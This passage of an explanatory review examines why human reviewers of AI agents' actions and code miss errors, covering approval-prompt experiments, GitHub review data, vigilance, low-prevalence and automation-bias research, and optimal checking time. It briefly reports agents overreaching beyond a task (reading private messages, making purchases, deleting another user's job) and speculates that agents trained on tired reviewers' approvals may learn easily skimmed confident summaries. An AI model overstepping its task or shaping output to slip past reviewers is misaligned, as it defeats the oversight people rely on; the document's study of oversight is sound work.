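Other features of the experiment could have the opposite effect. People who know they are being evaluated have a reason to be careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real agents also make mistakes that look reasonable. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. A reviewer would need to know more about the system to catch that than to catch an obviously destructive command.

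Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17 and 5 percent figures for early and late prompts describe different people. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random and nearly everyone got far enough to see it. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position at random. If the late group consisted mainly of people who clicked fast enough to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the apparent decay would be due to their being hastier from the start.

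Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default. In March, the company had been more cautious, writing that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. It is hard to tell how many users are that careful.

Data from real sessions agree with the experiment but are weaker evidence. In May and June 2026, Anthropic had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the gap does not measure the effect of the classifier. Some of the harmful actions may also have run under a standing permission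 rather than individual approval.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, found it entirely believable that constant approval prompts do not produce safe behaviour. He noted that the classifier still missed 11 percent of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

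### Two experiments with higher catch rates

People who approve actions one at a time sometimes catch most of the bad ones. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of these 7 actions and refused only about 6 percent of the actions the task required.

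The participants were not especially slow, averaging about 8 seconds per action. But each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or sum of money, more than a third of the actions were bad, and the session lasted only minutes. Any of these differences might explain why the participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Their errors also differed from the testers' errors. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly dangerous. Without that action, the catch rate would have been 68 percent.

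Yan also tested whether people do better with fewer prompts. Another 35 participants first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 67 percent of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40 percent in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the participants' own rules determined which actions reached them, but it does not support the idea that fewer prompts automatically bring closer scrutiny.

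Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted errors in code instead of commands. Each of 36 programmers completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

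The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first three tasks of this experiment to 51 percent in the last three. Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first solutions had performed. This feedback may have made them more careful, but practice may also have helped, and the experiment had no group without feedback to separate the two effects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Part of that difference is presumably the time spent repairing the code, so five more minutes of reading might not have exposed the other defects.

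| Experiment | Reviewers | Bad items | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Silent defects in 2 of 6 tasks | 39% |

### What programmers say about their own approvals

After their interviews, Salerno and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about permission requests. Respondents could choose more than one answer: 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though people may not notice or admit such a change in themselves.

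More than three quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, an average approval rate would hide good scrutiny of the few commands that matter most. But testers missed 86 percent of clearly dangerous commands, which is hard to reconcile with these answers unless the testers behaved very differently from programmers at work or the respondents overestimate how careful they are.

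*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61 percent among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code and 67 percent among the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. An organisation therefore cannot assume that people who review code carefully also check commands carefully. Code review can also miss the damage, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

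Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often developers had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

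### Four hundred reviewers of agent-written code

Programmers also approve finished changes. On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, an author submits a proposed change as a pull request, and a reviewer can approve it, request changes or comment without doing either. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of pull requests from coding agents, made over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10. They divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

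Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later half. These rates look low beside Anthropic's 97 percent because more than half of the reviews neither approved the change nor requested another version. Among individual reviewers, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less approving, and 20 percent did not change.

Yu and colleagues also sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience. From the first group to the last, comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half. A change may spend most of that time waiting in a queue, so the figure does not measure how long anyone spent reading.

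In the same projects, approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agent-written changes rose. Reviewers are therefore unlikely to have relaxed their standards for all changes. But the comparison does not track individual reviewers, and the human-written changes may have become harder if programmers handed their easier work to agents.

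### Earned trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was usually good and sensibly adjusted their standards. A growing backlog may have delayed reviews and pushed reviewers towards approval. Or reviewers may have become habituated, inspecting the code less after many uneventful reviews.

The researchers favour the explanation that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, mainly because those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer who had learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but still inspect them as closely. However, reviewers usually comment to point out problems, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if they read every line as before. It can also be reasonable for reviewers to spend less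 effort checking agents that have proved reliable.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the quality of the agents' code. Without that measurement, the fall in requests for changes could reflect either better code or reviewers catching less of the bad code. Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers request changes only when the code is bad, and that at first 14 percent of the agents' submissions are bad and reviewers catch 80 percent of those. They then request changes in 11.2 percent of reviews. That rate would fall to 5.6 percent if only 7 percent of submissions were bad and reviewers still caught 80 percent of them, or if 14 percent were still bad and reviewers caught only 40 percent.

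In the first case, the bad changes that slip through fall from 2.8 to 1.4 percent of all changes, while in the second, which is the only one that is decay, they rise to 8.4 percent. Pull requests stayed about the same size, which counts against the work having become simpler. But code can improve without getting shorter, and all the main agents received updates during 2025. An independent re-review of early and late changes could help settle the question.

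### More changes reviewed, or less review of each

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, point out that other GitHub records show the opposite of the weakening that Yu and colleagues reported. They found that over 50 percent of the agent-written changes that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this share had fallen towards 14 percent, the usual level for human-written changes.

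Both results can be true, because one measures whether anybody reviewed a change and the other measures how repeat reviewers responded. A project may start reviewing every agent-written change while each review becomes more superficial. Whether a change was reviewed also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1 percent of the agent-written changes in the data of Agarwal and colleagues, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. That developer is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool.

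In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests and found visible human participation in only 15.9 percent. They could not detect people who read the code and approved it without comment. In projects that received both agent-written and human-written pull requests, people visibly took part in about 30 percent of each, so a low figure for agents does not by itself show that AI reduced scrutiny. However, about a quarter of human comments on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones.

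*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) likewise reports that human comments per thousand lines of code fell for all kinds of changes in open-source AI projects. The rate for changes without detected AI use converged on the lower rate for AI-assisted ones. Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny or code that needed more correction. Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trust AI-written changes less than human ones, but the survey did not observe how they review them.

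### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the internal records of a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling accepted changes per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The volume of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

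| Share of all changes | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

The first row shows that the company let more changes through without human review. The second row also reflects a change in the reviews that remained. The share of human-reviewed changes that received a written comment fell from about 44 to about 31 percent. The typical reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed responses and approved most of the extra work without comment.

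He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Those labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a final decision. Review seems to have thinned because of the volume of work more than because of a special trust in AI.

A silent approval may not be nominal, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. The share of the company's changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly, whereas it might have risen if reviewers had begun to miss many more serious errors. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They caution that reversals do not capture every defect, and that rapid growth in new changes dilutes the share that are reversals. Nobody planted errors in the company's code, so the share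 of errors reviewers caught is unknown both before and after the shift.

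## Why reviewers miss rare errors

Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw early in a session and nearly all of those they saw late. Psychologists have described several mechanisms that could contribute to such failures. Attention fades during a long watch. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. They stop examining prompts they have seen many times, and they accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence should make them doubt it. Over months or years, they may also lose the skill to recognise errors. These mechanisms can operate together, but they need different remedies. For example, rest may restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't help a reviewer who lacks the skill to read code.

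### Loss of vigilance during a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they were on patrol. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he devised a simple imitation of the task. A pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second and skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes. Participants watched for up to two hours and reported each skip. About 1 step in 100 was a skip, the same rate as the earlier example of 1,000 items with 10 bad ones.

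Accuracy in monitoring tasks fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to the review *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Shalev reports in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* that a half-hour break fully restored performance. A telephone message urging participants to try harder also sharply improved it, but warning them to expect more signals at a particular time had no effect.

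The cause is still in dispute. Klein and Feltmate (*The vigilance decrement*, 2025) trace the disagreement to two experiments published in 1963. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers grew less willing to report a doubtful signal, while J. Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they grew less able to detect one. Observers may also stop looking for a while. While looking away, they report neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a combination of the other two explanations.

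An approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, unlike the skips in Mackworth's test, which lasted only a moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to a person who watches an agent work and must interrupt it in time.

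Loss of alertness may matter less when reviewers set their own pace. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants' physiological arousal, measured by smartwatch, fell gradually over the session, yet they caught more defects in the second half than in the first. Arousal also did not differ reliably between the defects they caught and those they missed. Feedback they received halfway through may have outweighed any loss of alertness.

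### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This is called the low-prevalence effect, and it occurs even when people can look at each image for as long as they like.

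Signal detection theory explains the effect by treating a reviewer's ability to tell bad items from good ones separately from their willingness to refuse an item. Suppose a reviewer examines each item, and a number *x* measures how suspicious it seems to them. Good items average 0 and bad items average 2, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the averages, here two standard deviations, measures the reviewer's ability. The reviewer refuses every item above some cut-off. Because the two curves overlap, a higher cut-off spares more good items but also lets more bad ones through.

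An impression of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2) times as likely to come from a bad item as from a good one. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, the reviewer should refuse an item when this ratio exceeds the number of good items per bad item, (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm (refusing a good item) and divided by the cost of a miss. Solving for *x* gives

best cut-off = 1 + ½ ln[((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

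| Error rate | Cost of a miss | Best cut-off | Bad items caught | Good items refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 99 times a false alarm | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |

Suppose that missing a bad item and refusing a good one are equally serious mistakes. When the share of bad items falls from half to 1 percent, the catch rate that minimizes total mistakes falls from 84 to about 10 percent, even though the reviewer is just as able as before. If 10 of a day's 1,000 items are bad, this reviewer stops about one of them and refuses a good item every second day. That makes about 9.5 mistakes a day, nearly all of them misses. With the cut-off that was best when half the items were bad, the reviewer would stop 8.4 of the bad items but refuse 157 good ones, making 159 mistakes. The reviewer who lets nine bad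 items through is therefore doing the job correctly, but their refusal rates for bad and good items differ by only about 0.1, which is close to the difference for a nominal reviewer.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the 99 good items for every bad one, and the best cut-off returns to 1. Part of the lost catch rate therefore depends on incentives. If colleagues complain about every delay and nobody traces a missed error back to the person who approved it, the reviewer has good reason to set a high cut-off. Experiments also suggest that incentives matter. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports in its subtitle that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect. But with the lower cut-off, the organisation must accept 157 unjustified refusals a day. A reviewer can reduce both kinds of mistake only by distinguishing good items from bad more accurately,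 for example with more time or better information.

### Whether people behave as the theory predicts

In most experiments, when targets are rare, people change their cut-off for reporting one, not their ability to detect it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, participants became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their ability showed no reliable change. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

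The shift was larger when participants learned after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, participants mostly learn that there was nothing to find. Many workplaces give no such feedback, so Caruso and colleagues think laboratory studies may overstate the effect in those workplaces. Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because researchers published striking results more readily than weak ones.

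In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months. Cancer remained rare, rising from about 0.3 to about 1 percent of cases. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12 percent. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

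The radiologists knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The false alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, which fits a stricter cut-off in the clinic, though the difference could be due to chance. The error rates imply a separation between good and bad cases of about 1.4 standard deviations in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. The radiologists may therefore also have been less able to tell good cases from bad in the clinic, but 100 cases are too few to be sure.

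A newer experiment emphasizes attention more. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, higher penalties for misses will help only to the extent that they keep people's minds on the task.

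Reviewers can also catch common kinds of error while missing rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Similarly, a reviewer may stay alert to an AI system's common mistakes but miss its more unusual ones, because each of those occurs so rarely.

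### A field experiment on labelling rare events

Companies often hire people to label the examples an AI system learns from, and the low-prevalence effect can carry over into the system. Epping, Caplin and colleagues studied this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), using images of white blood cells, some of them cancerous.

They first reanalysed laboratory data from students who knew in advance what share of the images showed cancerous cells. When the share was 10 percent, the students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate fell as the share rose. At 10 percent, a majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student. If each voter is more likely than not to miss a cell, adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. An organisation that responds to poor review by adding reviewers and taking a vote could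 have the same problem.

The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether cells were cancerous, either by answering yes or no or by moving a slider to show how likely they thought it was. A third of the images they saw had known answers, and they received feedback only on these. The share of cancerous cells among these images was either 20 or 50 percent, which, combined with the two ways of answering, made four conditions. In all four, 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells.

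When the feedback labelled 20 percent of cells as cancerous, individuals missed roughly 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells, whichever method they used to answer. When it labelled 50 percent as cancerous, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error were much closer to balanced. The unlabelled images were the same in both conditions, so participants had apparently set their cut-off according to how often the feedback labelled a cell as cancerous.

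Epping and colleagues also combined nine answers for each image. With feedback at 20 percent, the combined yes-or-no answers still missed 28 percent of the cancerous cells. The slider answers did better, because a hesitant "probably not" counts more towards a finding of cancer than a flat "no". The best result came from correcting the slider answers statistically. The researchers used images with known answers to estimate how far participants underestimated the chance of cancer, first for each person and then for the group, and adjusted the answers upwards. Misses fell to about 9 percent, with false alarms at about 3 percent. On its own, the correction for each person raised individual misses to 58 percent.

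The participants' answers contained much more information than their yes-or-no labels, which supports the view that the cut-off was a large part of the problem. However, the correction needs several people's estimates for each item, and most approval prompts get one click from one person. The 20 percent rate is also probably far higher than the rate of dangerous commands in ordinary coding.

### Habituation to repeated prompts

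A reviewer with a high cut-off for flagging errors examines an item and approves it when in doubt, whereas a habituated reviewer, who has seen many uneventful prompts, barely examines it. Habituation also differs from fatigue because it is specific to one kind of prompt. A reviewer who clicks through the fiftieth familiar request may still look closely at one in an unfamiliar form.

The fall in the testers' catch rate after 50 or more prompts could reflect habituation or a loss of vigilance, since prompts and minutes accumulate together. Dissanayake and colleagues instead varied what happened just before a silent defect. In some tasks the agent's code failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. Participants caught the silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when its task came immediately after such a failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between.

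If the difference is real, a single success undid the alertness that a visible failure had produced. But only six people contributed to the lower figure. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Overall, participants did no better after a visible failure, catching 40 percent of silent defects compared with 39 percent before one.

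The same researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users and found a similar cycle. One user recalled checking an AI system's work at first and then deciding it could be trusted: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. But several users said they deliberately checked less when little was at stake. This choice can look like habituation to an observer, but a person who has made it can reverse it when the stakes rise.

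### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It can affect the first item of the day as much as the last, and it can occur even when errors are common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) distinguishes it from anchoring, in which people agree more readily with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Approval prompts encourage both, because the reviewer sees the agent's proposed action first.

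The nearest measurement for current AI systems comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and did about as well with missing information as with objective errors. They might have missed the same errors in a colleague's draft, so the low catch rate does not by itself establish automation bias. To isolate the bias, researchers would have to compare reviewers who believe an AI system wrote a draft with reviewers who believe a person wrote the same draft.

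Reviewers may also assume that nothing is wrong when a system flags no problem. Participants in the coding experiment readily identified faults when the automatic checks failed, but missed most defects when the checks passed. Some seem to have treated a pass as proof that the code was correct, even though they knew the checks were limited. However, the comparison exaggerates the effect of trust, because a failed check came with an explanation of the fault, whereas participants had to find the defects themselves when the checks passed.

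### Loss of skill and the argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse the longer people oversee agents, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less its operator practises the skills needed to step in when it fails. Overseeing an agent takes attention, knowledge of what the agent is doing and expertise in the task. But people who hand work to agents get less practice at the task, lose track of its details and spend their time on repetitive approvals.

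They add that if developers train an agent on approvals from tired reviewers, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even harder. This mechanism is possible, but they do not measure how often it occurs.

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations performed without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The two periods involved different patients, and other conditions may have changed, so the study does not prove that the tool caused the decline.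 It also measured how well doctors find growths unaided, not how well they notice the tool's mistakes.

Skill matters for review. In the coding experiment, beginners in Python fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable relation to the catch rate. Frequent users were neither noticeably better reviewers nor noticeably worse, as they might be if using agents had weakened their skills. The experiment tested only 36 participants, on a single occasion, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

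Much of the other evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI, not people who oversee it. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. A programmer who delegates coding and approves the results both uses and oversees the agent, but a specialist who spends the day reading other people's code may stay practiced at it, even while growing tired or habituated. The argument is therefore stronger for people who oversee work they used to do themselves than for overseers in general.

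Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that these effects are modest and temporary, since people may learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines and autocomplete. They reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but authorise an agent's actions, often partway through a long plan. They also point out that a growing number of people report trouble staying attentive, and argue that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up.

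The contrast with search engines is the strongest part of this reply. Reports of difficulty today do not show that the difficulty will last, and rapid change could bring easier interfaces as well as harder tasks. But the objection also assumes that people will adapt by becoming better reviewers. Someone who approves a thousand sound actions may instead start to need stronger evidence of a problem before rejecting one, or may stop reading them. Either change saves effort and rarely causes visible trouble. Reviewers can learn which errors they miss only if they hear about them, and a programmer who approves a harmful command may never connect it with the damage that appears weeks later.

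## Less time for each item

Even an alert and skilled reviewer has a limited number of minutes. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on institutions that face a growing flow of AI-written documents, expresses this limit as an inequality. Real review is possible only if

number of items × minutes each item needs ≤ reviewers' available minutes

The time an item needs is how long a reviewer takes to examine it at the depth the organisation requires. In the earlier example, one reviewer with 1,000 items a day has time for 9.6 percent of the work.

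### What gives way when there is too much to review

Naito names two ways an overloaded organisation can respond: it can leave some items unreviewed, which shifts it to a lighter form of oversight, or review each item less thoroughly, which keeps the same form but lowers the catch rate. It can also make items wait. In the example, a reviewer who spent 5 minutes on each item would finish 96 a day while the backlog grew by 904, which few organisations would tolerate for long. The software company that set out to double its output let more changes through unreviewed, and its reviewers commented on a smaller share of the rest.

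Evidence from patent offices suggests that less time weakens review. Naito cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Promoted examiners also have more experience, which should have improved their work, so the loss of time is a plausible cause of the decline.

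An organisation may not notice that its reviewers are missing more errors, because it sees only the ones they catch. Suppose 1 percent of items are bad. If the volume doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 items a day and the share of bad items that reviewers catch halves from 70 to 35 percent, they still catch 7 a day but miss 13 instead of 3.

Hiring more reviewers only postpones when the work exceeds their capacity. If the work grows by 30 percent a year and capacity otherwise stays fixed, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the work by 95 percent gains 11.4 years. Slowing the growth is more effective, because halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

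These results follow from the assumed growth rates, and Naito calls the capacity limit an uncalibrated hypothesis. The argument concerns fields where anyone can submit work, such as patent examination and academic peer review. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital or bank that runs its own AI system, by contrast, can decide how many items the system produces.

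### How long a check is worth

The capacity limit takes the minutes each item needs as given. But an organisation might reasonably spend less time checking a system that rarely makes mistakes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how much less, using a formula from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden things. If an item contains an error, a reviewer who checks it for *V* minutes finds the error with probability

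1 − e^(−*V*/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is present. If κ is 5 minutes, a 5-minute check finds 63 percent of errors, a 10-minute check 86 percent and a 15-minute check 95 percent. Each extra 5 minutes finds 63 percent of the remaining errors, so it adds less than the 5 minutes before it.

Let *q* be the error rate, *R* the minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds, and *c* the minutes it costs somebody later if the reviewer misses it. Finding an error therefore saves *c* − *R* minutes. After *V* minutes, the chance of finding an error in the next minute is roughly (*q*/κ)·e^(−*V*/κ). The reviewer should continue as long as this chance multiplied by *c* − *R* is more than the one minute it costs. Setting the two equal gives

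best checking time = κ · ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

If the error rate is below the threshold *q*†, even the first minute of checking is not expected to be worth the time, so the best checking time is zero.

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes, and a missed error leads to 600 lost minutes. The threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Bad items missed per 1,000 items |
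|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

The last column stays the same above the threshold because the reviewer keeps checking each item until the expected number of undiscovered errors falls to 8.5 per 1,000 items. A more accurate system starts closer to that number, so the reviewer stops sooner. An organisation that replaces a system with a 10 percent error rate by one with a 1 percent error rate saves 11.5 minutes of checking per item but misses as many errors as before. A more accurate system reduces the number of errors that get through only if its error rate is below the threshold, where nobody checks.

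The catch rate in the table falls from 92 to 15 percent as the system improves. This decay does no harm here, because the same number of errors get through. A falling catch rate is a reason for alarm only if the error rate has not fallen enough to make up for it.

At a 1 percent error rate, the best checking time in the example is 50 seconds per item, so checking 1,000 items a day takes 1.7 people. A lone reviewer has 28.8 seconds per item, which is too little even by this lenient standard, and would catch about 9 percent of the errors.

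That reviewer could instead spend 9.6 minutes on each of 50 items chosen at random. If the formula is right, this would be worse, because a reviewer is most likely to find a problem in the first seconds spent on an item. Spreading the day evenly over all 1,000 items catches 0.9 of the 10 bad ones on average, while reviewing only 50 catches 0.4. This advantage depends on the reviewer being able to start searching almost at once. If it takes 20 seconds to open and understand each item first, the even spread catches only 0.3 bad items, while the sample still catches 0.4.

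### The cost of trusting a system too much

Suppose the system's true error rate is 10 percent, but the reviewer believes it is 1 percent. They check each item for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and they miss 85 bad items per 1,000 instead of 8.5. They appear to save about 12 minutes per item, including the time they don't spend on repairs. Once the time later lost to the missed errors is included, they lose 33.5 minutes per item.

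In general, a reviewer who believes the error rate is *m* times lower than it is loses κ·(*m* − 1 − ln *m*) minutes per item, provided they still check at all. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor causes a smaller loss. In the example, a reviewer who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses 7 minutes per item. A reviewer who is unsure how reliable a system is should therefore lean towards checking too much. A manager who measures only speed will prefer reviewers who trust too much, because the minutes saved show up the same day, while the missed errors show up later, often in somebody else's work.

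Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, which checked short AI-written briefs against company filings. When told that the drafting system's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. When told the true rate, it switched between checking everything and checking nothing, rather than adjusting its effort gradually as the formula recommends.

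The experiment used a single AI model and provides no direct evidence about people. For that, Lijo cites a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants used AI on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. They may have trusted the AI too much, but they may also have had little reason to check its work, since a mistake in an experiment has almost no consequences.

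### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that an item contains at most one serious error, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer keeps checking for the planned time even after finding an error. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate and counts every later cost, including costs that fall on other people.

Some of these assumptions matter little. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the share of items with missed errors is no longer constant, but it rises only slightly as the system improves, from 0.60 percent at an error rate of 30 percent to 0.84 percent at an error rate of 2 percent. When Lijo tried other relations between checking time and the chance of finding an error, the logarithmic rule no longer held, but reviewers who trusted too much were still never slower and never more accurate.

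The assumed loss from a missed error matters much more. Suppose a missed error causes a loss of 600 minutes in total, but the reviewer will hear about only 60 of them. The reviewer's threshold is then 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, so they have no reason to check a system that gets one item in ten wrong. If the loss is 60,000 minutes, the threshold falls below 0.01 percent, and even a 1 percent error rate justifies about 24 minutes of review per item.

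The formula also treats κ as constant, but the experiments on rare targets suggest that people are less likely to report an error when errors are rare. If κ rose from 5 to 10 minutes as the error rate fell from 10 to 1 percent, checking would no longer be worthwhile, and missed errors would rise from 8.5 to 10 per 1,000 items even though the system had become more accurate.

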